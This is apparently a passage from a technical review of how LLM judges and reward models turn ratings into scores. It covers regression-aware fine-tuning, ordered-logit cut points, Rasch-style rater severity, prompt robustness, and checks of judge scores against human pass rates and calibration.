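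The reward model described so far has a separate output for its numeric score. A developer can also train a judge to write its score as text, usually with cross-entropy loss, which is −log of the probability the model gave to the correct token. This loss doesn't depend on how far the wrong scores are from the correct one. If the correct score is 1, a judge that puts nearly all its probability on 5 gets the same penalty as one that puts it on 2, as long as both give the same probability to 1.

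Regression-aware fine-tuning (RAFT), which Lukasik and others introduced in 2025, replaces this with a squared error on the expected score:

RAFT loss = (correct score − the sum of k × p(k))²

The sum is the RAIL readout from *Regression-aware Inference with LLMs* (2024), which did badly for Mistral-7B without extra training. RAFT trains the model on the same quantity the developer will later read out. The calculation takes little compute for a short list of scores. *RELISH* (2026) points out that for numbers outside such a list, RAIL has to sample many answers or check a grid of candidate values.

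Squared error on the expected score constrains only the mean of the judge's score distribution. If the correct score is 4, a judge that gives 3 and 5 a probability of one half each has a loss of zero, just like a judge that is certain of 4. After training with this loss alone, the expected score is usable, but the probability the judge gives to 5 isn't a reliable estimate of the chance that a response deserves a 5. Both methods below counteract this by adding some cross-entropy loss on the score token.

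In TRACT, Chiang and colleagues combined RAFT with written explanations. They first trained a model on about 100,000 examples in which GPT-4 wrote both the explanation and the score. That model then wrote its own explanations for the same examples, and they trained a fresh copy of the base model on those explanations paired with GPT-4's original scores.

The second stage deals with the mismatch between GPT-4's explanations and the model's own, which are the only ones it has in use. After the first stage, the model's typical error on the training examples was 0.12 points with GPT-4's explanations but 0.63 with its own. After the second stage, the error was 0.45 with either the training explanations or newly written ones.

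The table shows average Pearson correlations with reference scores on four datasets, for Mistral-7B.

| Training | Explanation | Readout | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | None | Written score | 0.488 |
| Cross-entropy | GPT-4's | Written score | 0.557 |
| RAFT | None | Expected score | 0.623 |
| Cross-entropy | Model's own | Written score | 0.521 |
| Cross-entropy | Model's own | Expected score | 0.617 |
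| TRACT | Model's own | Expected score | 0.650 |

The last three rows separate two sources of improvement. With the same explanations, switching from the written to the expected score raised the correlation by 0.096, and switching to the squared-error loss added another 0.033. Most of the gain therefore came from the change in readout, which requires no training. Plain RAFT, which uses no explanations, came within 0.03 of the full method.

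TRACT treats every explanation the model writes as equally good. *REAL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses reinforcement learning to favour the better ones. For each response, the judge writes 16 explanations, and the software computes the expected score after each. Explanations that lead to an expected score close to the correct one become more likely. An ordinary training step also moves the score probabilities towards the correct score.

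Standard reinforcement learning would reward the judge only for writing exactly the right score. Two explanations that both lead to a 5 would earn the same reward, even if one left the judge 90% sure and the other 80%, whereas REAL gives them different rewards. REAL also tested a squared-error reward on the written score alone, which barely improved on TRACT, so the benefit depends on using the judge's probabilities.

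| Base model | RAFT with explanations | TRACT | Standard reinforcement learning | REAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.556 | 0.632 | 0.641 | 0.679 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.619 | 0.631 | 0.632 | 0.670 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.626 | not run | not run | 0.710 |

These are average correlations on the same four datasets. The RAFT column isn't comparable with Chiang and colleagues' 0.623 for Mistral, because the RAFT version in this table first writes an explanation in the style of GPT-4's. TRACT would have almost no advantage over the version without explanations, while REAL would still have a clear one. For both models with results for REAL and TRACT, REAL did slightly worse on the test set that resembles the training data and better on the three that don't. This suggests that REAL learned something more general than GPT-4's habits on familiar examples.

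All of these judges still learn from GPT-4's scores, and GPT-4 supplied many of the reference scores in the tests. As argued at the start of this section, a perfectly trained judge would return the mean score GPT-4 gives to similar responses, and that mean depends on GPT-4's cut points. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that biased labels would train the judge towards the wrong targets.

The conditional mean, which minimizes squared error, provably also gives the highest possible Pearson correlation with the correct scores, but so does any stretched or shifted version of it. For example, a judge's correlation would stay the same if it scored every response two points lower. For a pass mark, the typical size of the error is more informative. REAL reduced it from 1.10 to 0.97 points for Mistral-7B, which is still about a quarter of the range of a 1-to-5 scale.

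## Modelling scores as ordered categories

Squared-error regression assumes that the distances between scores equal the differences between their numbers. Ordinal regression instead estimates these distances from the ratings by fitting the threshold model directly, learning the cut points along with the utilities.

### Learning the cut points

With logistic noise, statisticians call the model the ordered logit. If the judge gives score k to a response with utility u, the loss for that rating is

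loss = −log [σ(tₖ − u) − σ(tₖ₋₁ − u)]

The expression in brackets is the model's probability for the observed score, so fitting the model means finding the utilities and cut points that make the observed ratings most probable. An example is the judge with cut points at −3, −2, −1 and 1, rating a response with a utility of 0.

| Score given | Probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 3.05 |
| 2 | 7% | 2.63 |
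| 3 | 15% | 1.90 |
| 4 | 46% | 0.77 |
| 5 | 27% | 1.31 |

Renaming the scores A to E would leave every loss the same.

Ratings can reveal the spacing of the cut points. Suppose 1,000 people with the same cut points rate this response, and 47, 72, 150, 462 and 269 of them give it scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 respectively. Then 47 people give at most 1 and 953 give more, and log(47/953) is −3.0. The same calculation at the other three boundaries gives −2.0, −1.0 and 1.0. If we set the response's utility at 0, these four values are the cut points.

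The developer can then test the model on a second response. If the second response's utility is one unit higher than the first's, all four of these log-odds should fall by one. If it gets both more 5s and more 1s than the first, no single utility fits, so the model is wrong for this kind of response.

In practice, each response gets far fewer than 1,000 ratings, so the fit has to pool information. With one rating per response and a separate free utility for each, the model cannot be estimated, because any score could be explained by the response's quality. A reward model pools information by computing u from the text, which gives similar responses similar utilities. The alternative is to have several judges or several prompts score the same responses.

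### Why the unit needs a convention

Ratings alone don't determine the zero point or the unit of utility. Even if the logistic curve has a fixed spread, a flexible model can stretch the scale by multiplying all the utilities and cut points by the same number. In the example, the band for a score of 4 runs from −1 to 1, and the model gives the right score a probability of 46%. Doubling all the utilities and cut points raises this to 76%, and multiplying them by five raises it to 99%.

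Afsharrad and colleagues prove that if a model places every training example inside its correct band, stretching the rewards and cut points always lowers the loss, so there is no finite best solution. This is a practical problem because large models can nearly memorize a training set. In their runs without any correction, cut points and rewards kept growing throughout training. Ratings that disagree about the same response would also limit the growth, since stretching greatly increases the loss on at least one of them.

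Their correction adds λ times the sum of the squared cut points to the loss. Choi and colleagues instead assume that utilities follow a normal curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. In both cases the analyst chooses the unit. Utilities from two fits with different values of λ are therefore not directly comparable, and a developer who uses them in reinforcement learning would have to retune the penalty that keeps the model near its starting point.

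### Fitting steps

The recipe below follows the training algorithm in Afsharrad and colleagues' paper, which applies to ratings with small changes.

1. Start from an instruction-tuned language model and replace its output layer with one that returns a single number.
2. Store the cut points in a form that keeps them in order. The first is a free number, and each later one equals the previous one plus exp(a), which is always positive.
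3. For each batch, compute the utilities, find the probability of each observed score, and add the penalty to the loss.
4. Update the model and the cut points together. The researchers used a learning rate 1,000 times higher for the cut points than for the model.
5. Choose λ on held-out data. Values between 0.1 and 5 worked best in their search, while smaller ones were unstable and values above 10 held the cut points too tightly.
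6. Plot the cut points during training. With a weak penalty they stayed level for long stretches and then jumped, and the researchers discarded models saved during a jump because their rewards were unreliable.

### Seven levels of preference

Afsharrad and colleagues applied this to graded comparisons rather than pointwise ratings. An annotator marks one of seven levels from −3 (the first response is significantly worse) to 3 (significantly better). The difference between the two rewards replaces u, and six cut points divide it into seven bands. Their most successful version places the cut points symmetrically around zero, so that "significantly better" and "significantly worse" require equally large differences.

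They trained three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on HelpSteer2 and on HelpSteer3, a later dataset with the same seven levels. The baselines were the margin loss, the scaled loss and a third heuristic, soft labels. Soft labels treat a strong preference as, say, a 95% chance of winning and a weak one as 65%. The table gives average accuracy on RewardBench, in percent. The last row averages the six set-ups.

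| Data and base model | Ordered logit | Margin | Scaled | Soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, Llama | 84.3 | 80.2 | 75.7 | 72.2 |
| HelpSteer2, Mistral | 77.9 | 74.9 | 80.0 | 69.4 |
| HelpSteer2, Zephyr | 76.8 | 76.8 | 78.1 | 80.7 |
| HelpSteer3, Llama | 80.7 | 77.1 | 78.1 | 80.5 |
| HelpSteer3, Mistral | 74.9 | 72.7 | 75.6 | 69.9 |
| HelpSteer3, Zephyr | 76.4 | 70.7 | 73.0 | 70.0 |
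| Average | 78.5 | 75.4 | 76.8 | 73.8 |

The ordered logit performs best in three of the six set-ups, and heuristics do better in the others. It still has the best average performance, so it is a sensible default for a developer who doesn't want to try every heuristic.

The individual gaps are hard to interpret because each comes from a single training run. A robustness experiment in the same paper gives a rough idea of the noise. The researchers retrained the Llama model after moving 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the labels by one level. Its accuracy ranged from 80.8% to 84.6%, which they describe as essentially unchanged from 84.3%. By that standard, only the largest gaps in the table are informative, and the 4.1-point lead over the margin loss on HelpSteer2 is only slightly larger than this 3.8-point range.

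That experiment also supports less than the paper claims. Afsharrad and colleagues present the moved labels as a model of annotators who consistently use the wrong thresholds, and say the learned cut points absorb the bias. But each label moved up or down with equal probability, so the errors mostly cancel. Afsharrad and colleagues didn't test an annotator who always overstates preferences, which would move every label away from zero.

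### Predicting the level

Predicting the level of preference on new pairs is a better test of learned cut points than RewardBench accuracy. The researchers compared the ordered logit with the three heuristics on 448 held-out pairs from HelpSteer2. The heuristics have no cut points, so the researchers froze each trained reward model and fitted six cut points to its reward differences.

| Method | Exact level | Within one level | Within two levels |
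|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered logit, trained together | 29.7% | 72.5% | 92.9% |
| Margin, cut points added later | 16.1% | 48.7% | 59.6% |
| Soft labels, cut points added later | 12.9% | 47.8% | 78.1% |
| Scaled, cut points added later | 10.9% | 37.1% | 44.0% |

An exact accuracy of 29.7% is modest, since 22% of HelpSteer2's pairs are ties and always answering "about equal" would probably be right for about a fifth of the test. The same model was exactly right on 60.2% of its training pairs, which suggests it memorized a good deal. The paper's summary cites higher figures, about 55% exact and 85% within one level, but these come from HelpSteer3 validation data, and the researchers also used validation data to choose the checkpoint.

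Afsharrad and colleagues conclude that fitting cut points after training a reward model can't recover what joint training learns, but the heuristics' low scores suggest another explanation. Picking one of seven levels at random would be exactly right 14% of the time, and two of the three heuristics did worse. The researchers fitted the cut points on the same pairs used to train the reward models, where memorization may have exaggerated the reward differences. The cut points would then be in the wrong places for new pairs. Fitting them on a few hundred unseen pairs would be a fairer test, and would take little extra work for developers who already have a reward model.

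### Smaller errors or a smaller unit

When a reward model ranks a pair wrongly, the error margin is how much higher it scores the worse response. On RewardBench, the paper reports an average error margin of 3.827 for an ordinary Bradley-Terry model and 0.501 for the ordered logit, which is 87% lower. The largest margins were about 20 and 2.5, respectively.

These margins are in raw reward units, and the paper doesn't describe any rescaling. The ordered logit, unlike the Bradley-Terry loss, has a penalty that keeps its rewards small. Dividing all the Bradley-Terry rewards by 7.6 would leave every ranking the same but reduce the average error margin to 0.50 and the largest to about 2.6. Both figures would then nearly match the ordered logit's, so a change of unit could account for most of the 87%.

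The number of errors fell from 433 to 282, and this count doesn't depend on the rewards' unit. Showing that the errors also became milder would require dividing each model's error margins by a typical gap between its rewards, such as its average lead on pairs it ranks correctly.

### From comparisons back to ratings

Replacing the reward difference with the reward of one response turns this method into a model of pointwise ratings. The mathematics barely changes, but the assumptions are stronger. One set of cut points has to hold for every prompt and rater, and effects such as an annotator's dislike of the prompt no longer cancel out.

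*Dependent Dirichlet Process Rating Model (DDP-RM)* (2012) avoids this assumption by grouping people into clusters, each with its own cut points. A developer with three judges can more simply fit separate cut points for each judge, provided the judges all score many of the same responses.

### Probabilities for nine ordered scores

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) keeps the scores from 1 to 9 but has no cut points. Its reward model reads the probabilities that a language model gives to the nine digits, as for an expected score. The training data are ordinary comparisons with one winner. The loss is the negative log of the chance that a score drawn for the chosen response is higher than one drawn for the rejected response:

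P(chosen wins) = the sum, over every score s, of p₁(s) × P(rejected response scores below s)

where p₁(s) is the probability of score s for the chosen response. Suppose the chosen response has a 60% chance of an 8 and a 40% chance of a 7, and the rejected one has an even chance of a 7 or a 6. An 8 always wins and a 7 wins half the time, so the total is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. The other 20% is a tie at 7, which counts as a failure.

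This loss uses only the order of the digits, so it would be the same if they stood for 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. The spacing assumption applies again when the model is used, because the final reward is the expected score. Using the most likely digit instead lowered accuracy by 8.7 to 17.5 points, mainly because of ties.

The new loss beat Bradley-Terry by 1.1 to 2.1 points on all the benchmarks when both used the same 32-billion-parameter base model. The larger gains of 2.9% to 7.4% in the paper's summary come from comparisons with earlier reward models, which had different base models and training data.

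Training on comparisons alone pushes the chosen response's score towards 9 and the rejected one's towards 1, even if people would call both mediocre, so the digits have no fixed meaning. To fix this, the researchers added labels to the training data and steered the model to score good responses 7 to 9, normal ones 4 to 6 and bad ones 1 to 3. When they tested it on 100 clearly good and 100 clearly bad responses picked by experts, most of the scores fell in the intended ranges. This is encouraging for anyone who needs a pass mark, though middling responses would be a harder test. Adding the labels raised accuracy by 1.1 to 2.1 points on a benchmark with checkable answers but lowered it by 0.2 to 2.4 points on RewardBench. The researchers attribute the drop to errors in labels that an AI model had written with only light correction.

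### Judges as raters

Examiners faced the problem of strict and lenient raters long before language models existed. One of their tools is the many-facet Rasch model, which gives the rater a separate term. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, applied it to language models that rated social media comments for hatefulness. The model is

log(pₖ / pₖ₋₁) = θ − δ − α − τₖ

Here pₖ is the probability that a rater gives answer k to a question about a comment, and pₖ₋₁ is the probability of the next lower answer. θ is the hatefulness of the comment, δ is the difficulty of the question, α is the severity of the rater and τₖ is the cut point between the two answers. All four are in logits, the unit of log-odds. One extra logit of severity divides the odds of the higher answer by about 2.7.

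The model can separate a judge's severity from the quality of the responses only if judges score some of the same responses. If one judge scores all the legal answers and another scores all the poems, low scores for the poems could mean either that the second judge is strict or that the poems are bad.

Severity estimated this way also doesn't convert to a fixed number of points. Suppose a second judge is one unit stricter than the judge with cut points at −3, −2, −1 and 1. For a response with a utility of 1, the stricter judge's mean score is about half a point lower (3.83 against 4.32). For a response with a utility of 3, it is only about a fifth of a point lower (4.66 against 4.85). Subtracting the average difference from the lenient judge's scores would correct the first response too little and the second too much.

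Sachdeva and Boudol used the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, in which 11,143 people answered ten questions about 50,070 comments. The questions range from whether a comment is negative or disrespectful to whether it calls for violence or genocide. Nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 3.3 70B, answered the same questions. Because people wrote the comments, the results may not carry over to judges of AI responses.

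A high score here means a hateful comment, so a severe rater flags less. All nine models were less severe than the median person. Severity was −1.27 for Llama and −0.18 for GPT-5.4, so Llama had about three times GPT-5.4's odds of choosing the more hateful of two neighbouring answers. Across 33 models, the more capable ones tended to flag less, with a correlation of 0.52.

However, one severity figure per judge was not enough: when the researchers let severity vary by question, they found a significant deviation in 30 of the 90 combinations of model and question. The models labelled comments "hate speech" more readily than their overall severity predicted, but generally identified dehumanization, violence or genocide less readily. In one comment about violent acts against disabled people, about 88% of both people and models identified a call for violence, but 75% of the people and only 11%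 of the models identified a call for genocide. Severity also depended on the prompt. MiniMax M2.5's severity moved from −0.40 to −1.03 when it answered one question at a time, and reversing the order of the questions shifted the severity of the four least capable models.

### Cut points out of order

Sachdeva and Boudol also fitted cut points to the nine models' answers on 5,990 comments. The cut points were in increasing order for four questions, including those on sentiment and respect. They had one step out of order for each of the questions on insult and status, and no overall order for the questions on dehumanization, violence and genocide.

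Agreement between the models did not reveal this. Krippendorff's alpha for the violence question was 0.758, measured on a smaller set of 70 comments. A plausible explanation is that whether a comment calls for violence is close to a yes-or-no question. If the models nearly always answer "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree", they can agree well while hardly using the three answers in between. People seem to have had similar trouble, since the study's human scale reduces these three questions to two answers each.

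Cut points can be out of order in the Rasch model only because it defines them differently from the threshold model. Suppose there are three scores, 0, 1 and 2, with Rasch cut points of 1 and −1. For a response at 0 on the scale, the log-odds of a 1 against a 0 are −1 and those of a 2 against a 1 are +1, so the probabilities of scores 0, 1 and 2 are 42%, 16% and 42%. The most likely score is 2 for a better response and 0 for a worse one, so it is never 1. With the cut points in order, at −1 and 1, the probabilities for the response at 0 would be 21%, 58% and 21%.

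*On the Structure of Ordered Latent Trait Models* (Tutz, 2019) explains that the threshold model's cut points can't be out of order, because the model describes the chance of scoring at least k, which has to fall as k rises. The model would represent the same 42%, 16% and 42% split as a narrow middle band between cut points at about −0.3 and 0.3.

Psychometricians disagree about what disordered cut points mean. David Andrich, who developed the Rasch model for rating scales, regards them as an anomaly. Raymond Adams and colleagues dispute this, and Tutz agrees with them on the mathematics, arguing that the model doesn't require ordered cut points. Many practitioners merge categories anyway. In *DRIVE-T* (2025), a study of ratings of data visualizations, the last two cut points were 0.88 and 0.83. The researchers acknowledged that the model doesn't require order, but still merged the two lowest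 and the two highest categories, which removed the disorder.

A reversal of 0.05 is weak evidence of a fault. *Measuring How Students Rely on Generative AI in Academic Writing* (2026) gives stronger grounds for merging categories. On its 7-point scale, the cut points next to "slightly disagree" were out of order for 18 of 20 questions. In every part of the questionnaire, students chose that answer less often than either of the answers next to it. In one part, it made up 58 of 1,527 answers. The researchers recommend a 5-point scale.

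For a judge, disorder is best treated as a reason to count how often each score occurs. If the judge gives hardly any 6s, the developer can rewrite the description of a 6 or merge it with a neighbouring score. If the judge gives many 6s, the disorder may be just estimation error. Neither finding shows whether the higher scores went to better responses.

### One judge under four versions of a prompt

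A rating model can also treat different versions of a prompt as if they were different raters. Choi and colleagues did this with the graded response model, which is the ordered logit with one more parameter:

P(score at least k) = σ(a × (u − tₖ₋₁))

The prompt had four versions: the original, one with typos in five words, one with three extra line breaks and one with synonyms for five words. Each version has its own cut points and its own discrimination, a, which is high when the version adds little noise. Each response has the same utility in all versions.

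Choi and colleagues derive two measures from the fit. Marginal reliability is the variance of the estimated utilities divided by the sum of that variance and the utilities' average uncertainty. At a value of 0.7, estimation error makes up 30% of that sum, and they accept any value above 0.7. Prompt variation is based on the spread in utility among responses that received the same score. It is the standard deviation of that spread across the four versions, divided by the mean spread, and they accept values up to 0.10.

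The table shows both measures for seven judges at temperature zero, on the helpfulness of AI responses and the relevance of news summaries.

| Judge | Helpfulness: prompt variation | Helpfulness: reliability | Relevance: prompt variation | Relevance: reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.03 | 0.86 | 0.25 | 0.91 |
| GPT-4o | 0.08 | 0.84 | 0.05 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.30 | 0.67 | 0.04 | 0.93 |
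| Qwen3-30B | 0.27 | 0.72 | 0.17 | 0.86 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.37 | 0.78 | 0.09 | 0.89 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.13 | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.83 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.28 | 0.66 | 0.17 | 0.92 |

Only GPT-4o passed on both tasks, and no judge passed on every criterion. GPT-4o-mini had the lowest prompt variation on relevance but one of the highest on helpfulness, so a developer can't assume that a result on one task will hold on another. The exact values deserve some caution because each summarizes only four prompts, and the study doesn't report how much they would vary if all four prompts were identical.

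Choi and colleagues recommend more detailed instructions for judges with high prompt variation, and report further gains from asking for step-by-step reasoning. In their test on chatbot dialogue, asking for reasoning helped only some judges. Adding it to detailed instructions reduced GPT-4o's variation on naturalness from 0.10 to 0.01, but raised GPT-4o-mini's from 0.21 to 0.47. GPT-4o-mini got worse on all five criteria.

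Prompt variation also misses a uniform shift in scores. Suppose the typos make a judge score every response one point lower, and no response already had the lowest score. Responses that shared a score still share one, so the spread within each score is unchanged and the measure is zero, even though many responses now fail the pass mark. The shift would move every fitted cut point, so a developer with a pass mark should compare the cut point at that mark across the versions.

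Their comparison with people has a similar problem. They measure the distance between the distributions of utilities inferred for the judge and for people, and interpret a large distance as a possible sign of leniency or strictness. But the fitting procedure centres utilities near zero, so uniform leniency would mostly affect the judge's cut points. The two distributions can also match when the judge and the people rank individual responses quite differently.

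### Wrong criteria, mixed qualities and empty categories

All these models estimate whatever drives a judge's scores, which may not be what the developer cares about. If a judge rewards length under every version of the prompt, length will count as quality in the fitted model, and estimated reliability will be high. Something close to this happened in Choi and colleagues' image-rating tasks. Marginal reliability was between 0.80 and 0.96, higher than on most of the text tasks, yet the judges' scores for individual images had almost no correlation with human scores. Estimating the cut points more precisely would not help, because the judges and the people seem to have been rating different things.

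Learned cut points also cannot separate two qualities, such as accuracy and liveliness, that a judge has mixed into one score. The ten questions in the hate speech study made it possible to detect that models and people weighed things differently, which a single overall score from 1 to 10 does not allow. A developer who suspects that a score mixes qualities can collect a separate score for each, fit a model to each and choose explicitly how to weight them.

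The last limit is that ratings can only locate cut points between scores the judge uses. If a judge gives only 7s, 8s and 9s, the ratings locate two cut points, one on each side of the 8. Choi and colleagues note that this makes judges' cut points hard to compare, since a judge that uses five scores has four and a judge that uses three has two. Software with a penalty or a prior may still report a cut point between 5 and 6, but that value reflects the penalty or prior rather than the judge's ratings. Cut points next to rare scores are also poorly estimated. If 5 ratings in 1,000 fall below a cut point, the log-odds there have a standard error of about 0.45 logits, compared with 0.07 if 300 do. Collecting more ratings of the same good responses reduces this error only slowly. Adding responses that deserve low scores works better, and it also shows whether the judge will use the bottom of the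 scale at all.

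## Checking scores against the decision they feed

Before relying on a judge, a developer should have people rate some of the same responses, then compare the two sets of scores. Most such comparisons test only whether the judge and the people rank responses alike, which is not enough when the scores are used for a pass mark or a published average. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (Lyu and Thompson, 2026) checked ranking, level and averages on the same data.

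Lyu and Thompson's data come from a survey in which US workers assessed AI responses to tasks from their own occupations. The workers rated how a manager would view each response on a nine-point scale, where 1 meant it needed a complete rework, 7 meant it was minimally sufficient without edits and 9 meant it was of superior quality. Lyu and Thompson count a 7 or higher as acceptable. The test set has 4,501 ratings, one per response. The 33 judge configurations combine models from six families with different prompts, examples and training, so they are not independent.

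The table shows five of them. Pair accuracy measures ranking, and mean bias is the judge's average score minus the workers'. "Listwise" means the judge saw all the responses to a task, usually five, in one prompt. The others scored one response at a time.

| Judge | Pair accuracy | Mean bias | Responses accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, fine-tuned, listwise | 0.658 | −0.65 | 51.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, fine-tuned | 0.596 | +1.21 | 89.8% |
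| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.595 | −3.23 | 3.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.545 | +0.12 | 78.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.507 | +0.91 | 97.9% |
| Word-frequency model | 0.643 | −0.05 | 43.5% |
| Workers | | | 61.1% |

### Agreement on ranking

Pair accuracy compares the judge with the workers on every pair of same-task responses that the workers scored differently. The judge gets 1 for ordering the pair as the workers did, 0 for reversing it and ½ for a tie. Random guessing averages 0.5. Twenty-five of the 33 configurations reached at least 0.60, and the median was 0.631.

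Leaving out ties can make a poor judge look accurate. Llama gave nearly every response an 8, and it scored the two responses differently in only 5.1% of the pairs. It ordered 63.1% of those pairs correctly, equal to the median above. Counting each tie as half correct gives 0.051 × 0.631 + 0.949 × 0.5 = 0.507, barely better than guessing. A developer should therefore report both the judge's accuracy and the share of pairs it didn't tie.

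Ranking agreement can also come from shallow cues. The word-frequency model in the table is a linear regression that predicts a rating from the words in the response. Lyu and Thompson trained it on 36,649 other ratings from the survey, which most of the judges didn't have. Its input didn't include the task or the occupation, yet it had higher ranking agreement than most of the language models. Agreement at this level therefore doesn't show that a judge has assessed whether the work is right.

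What counts as good agreement between a judge and people depends on how well people agree with each other. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), the best judge on one dataset had a kappa of 0.753 with people, who had a kappa of 0.920 with each other. On another dataset the best judge's kappa was only 0.620, but that is the better result because it exceeded the human kappa of 0.562.

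### Why ranking leaves the level open

Even perfect ranking within tasks would say nothing about how many responses are acceptable. Lyu and Thompson prove this with a short construction. Take the scores for one task and replace each score x with

new score = a × x + b

where a is any positive number. The order of the responses stays the same. Now pick any mean m for the task and set b = m − a × (old mean). The new mean is a × (old mean) + b, which equals m. Repeating this for every task, with a different m each time, gives the tasks any means at all without changing a single comparison between two responses to the same task. An occupation's mean is a weighted average of its task means, so it can move just as freely.

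In their example, a worker rates five case summaries 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9, and a judge rates them 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, so a is 1 and b is −4. The judge ranks the summaries in the same order as the worker, but the worker accepts three of them and the judge accepts none.

The construction assumes that scores can be any real number, but on a nine-point scale, five different whole-number scores must average between 3 and 7. That range is still wide enough to turn a typical task from good to poor. In the real data, Lyu and Thompson found more than 7,000 pairs of tasks where a judge reproduced the workers' order within both tasks while the two means moved in opposite directions by at least 0.6 points.

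### Agreement on levels

The simplest test of whether a judge's scores are too high or too low is the mean bias, the average of its scores minus the workers'. For all 33 configurations, this differed from zero by more than sampling error would explain. Twenty-nine scored below the workers and four above, and the median bias was −1.18. Ranking accuracy was a poor guide to this bias. Claude Opus 4.7 and the fine-tuned Qwen have almost the same pair accuracy, but their average scores differ by 4.4 points on a nine-point scale.

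A mean bias near zero can also mislead. GPT-OSS had the smallest bias, +0.12, yet it accepted 78.4% of responses, 17.3 percentage points more than the workers did.

| | Scores | Mean | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers | 4, 5, 6, 6, 7, 7, 8, 9, 9, 9 | 7.0 | 6 of 10 |
| Judge | 4, 5, 7, 7, 7, 8, 8, 8, 8, 8 | 7.0 | 8 of 10 |

The judge scores every 9 as an 8, which lowers its mean, and every 6 as a 7, which raises it. The two errors cancel in the mean, but the pass rate is still too high because the 6s now pass and the 9s still pass as 8s.

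Lyu and Thompson attribute the gap to compression. The standard deviation of GPT-OSS's scores was 0.83 times the workers', which left more of its scores near the pass mark. But compression alone doesn't seem to explain the whole gap. If both sets of scores followed normal curves with the reported means and spreads, rounded to whole numbers, the workers would accept about 60% and GPT-OSS about 64%. Most of the 17-point gap must therefore come from the shape of the distribution, as in the invented example. The safest check is to compare pass rates at the actual pass mark and at the marks on either side of it.

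This also applies to choosing between judges. Lyu and Thompson repeatedly split the tasks in half, chose a judge on one half and tested it on the other. When they chose the judge with the best pair accuracy, its acceptance rate differed from the workers' by 10.5 points on average. When they chose the judge with the closest acceptance rate, the difference was 5.8 points, and pair accuracy was only 0.018 lower. Choosing by mean bias was worst, because it always picked GPT-OSS.

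A matching pass rate is not enough when each verdict has consequences. A judge that accepted 61.1% of responses at random would match the workers' rate but agree with them on only about 52% of responses. A developer running a gate also needs to know the share of bad responses the judge accepts and the share of good ones it rejects.

Some disagreements about score level don't affect pass/fail decisions. In *GANDR* (2026), which covers AI-generated legal answers, two annotators gave a 5 to every answer that the judge had rated 4. Treating 4 and 5 as the same score raised exact agreement to 86% and changed no pass/fail decision. Exact agreement would therefore make the judge look worse than it is for pass/fail use, although its lower scores would still reduce a published average.

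### Agreement on averages

Benchmarks often group scores by subject, occupation or assistant and compare the means. The usual statistic is the correlation between the judge's group means and the human ones. This correlation can fall even as the judge gets better at ranking individual responses.

Lyu and Thompson found this with the fine-tuned Qwen model. They kept the model fixed and replaced a prompt that covered one response at a time with a listwise prompt that included worked examples.

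| Agreement with workers | One at a time | Listwise with examples |
|---|---|---|
| Pair accuracy | 0.596 | 0.658 |
| Rank correlation, single responses | 0.214 | 0.263 |
| Correlation of task means | 0.215 | 0.096 |
| Correlation of occupation means | 0.254 | 0.087 |

The three changes in correlation appeared again on 4,646 ratings of other tasks by other workers, and each exceeded a threshold set in advance. Much of the result probably comes from the listwise prompt's instruction to rate each response relative to the others. A judge that spreads five responses around the middle of the scale will give easy and hard tasks similar means. Consistent with this, the between-task share of the judge's score variance fell from 29.5% to 11.8%. For four models without fine-tuning, the same change improved the ranking and caused no clear loss in the means, so the loss is not a general effect of listwise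 prompts.

Many reports turn mean scores into a verdict for each group. These verdicts can look accurate even when the judge makes no distinctions. Workers accepted a majority of responses in 68.7% of 307 occupations, so a rule that called every occupation acceptable would disagree with the workers' majority in 31.3%. GPT-OSS disagreed in 30.9%, about the same as that rule, and Opus disagreed in 68.4%.

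The size of a score difference needs its own check. *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026) compared a judge with one human rater on 20 pairs of code samples. Each pair contained the raw output of a decompiler, which reconstructs source code from a compiled program, and a version tidied up by a language model. The judge's scores correlated with the human's at 0.77, and both nearly always preferred the tidied version. But the judge's scores showed an improvement 2.8 times as large as the human's, mainly because the judge scored the raw output much lower. With only one human rater, the exact factor means little, but reporting only the correlation would have hidden the discrepancy.

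### Calibrating on human ratings

If a judge's scores are consistently too low, the developer can learn a conversion from judge scores to human ones. Isotonic regression, a common method, assumes only that a higher judge score never converts to a lower human one, so the judge's scores don't need to be equally spaced. The table shows an example with an invented set of 500 responses that both the judge and people have rated.

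| Judge's score | Responses | Mean human rating | Converted score | People giving 7 or more | Converted chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 5.8 | 5.8 | 40% | 40% |
| 6 | 100 | 6.9 | 6.7 | 57% | 55% |
| 7 | 100 | 6.5 | 6.7 | 53% | 55% |
| 8 | 200 | 7.2 | 7.2 | 68% | 68% |

1. Group the responses by the judge's score and find the mean human rating in each group.
2. Look for neighbouring groups in the wrong order. Here, responses that the judge scored 6 have a higher human mean than those it scored 7.
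3. Merge those groups and give both their joint mean, 6.7. Repeat until the means never fall as the judge's score rises. The result is the rising set of values with the smallest squared error.
4. Test the conversion on responses that played no part in fitting it. Lyu and Thompson divided the tasks into five groups, fitted the conversion on four and applied it to the fifth, in turn.

Calibration worked well for the mean, leaving a bias of at most 0.003 points for each of the 32 judges with near-complete scores. It helped much less with individual responses. The best judge's converted scores explained 8.5% of the variance in the workers' ratings, and their typical error was 1.85 points, compared with 1.94 for predicting the overall mean for every response. Calibration can move and merge a judge's scores, but it can't separate good responses from bad ones that received the same score.

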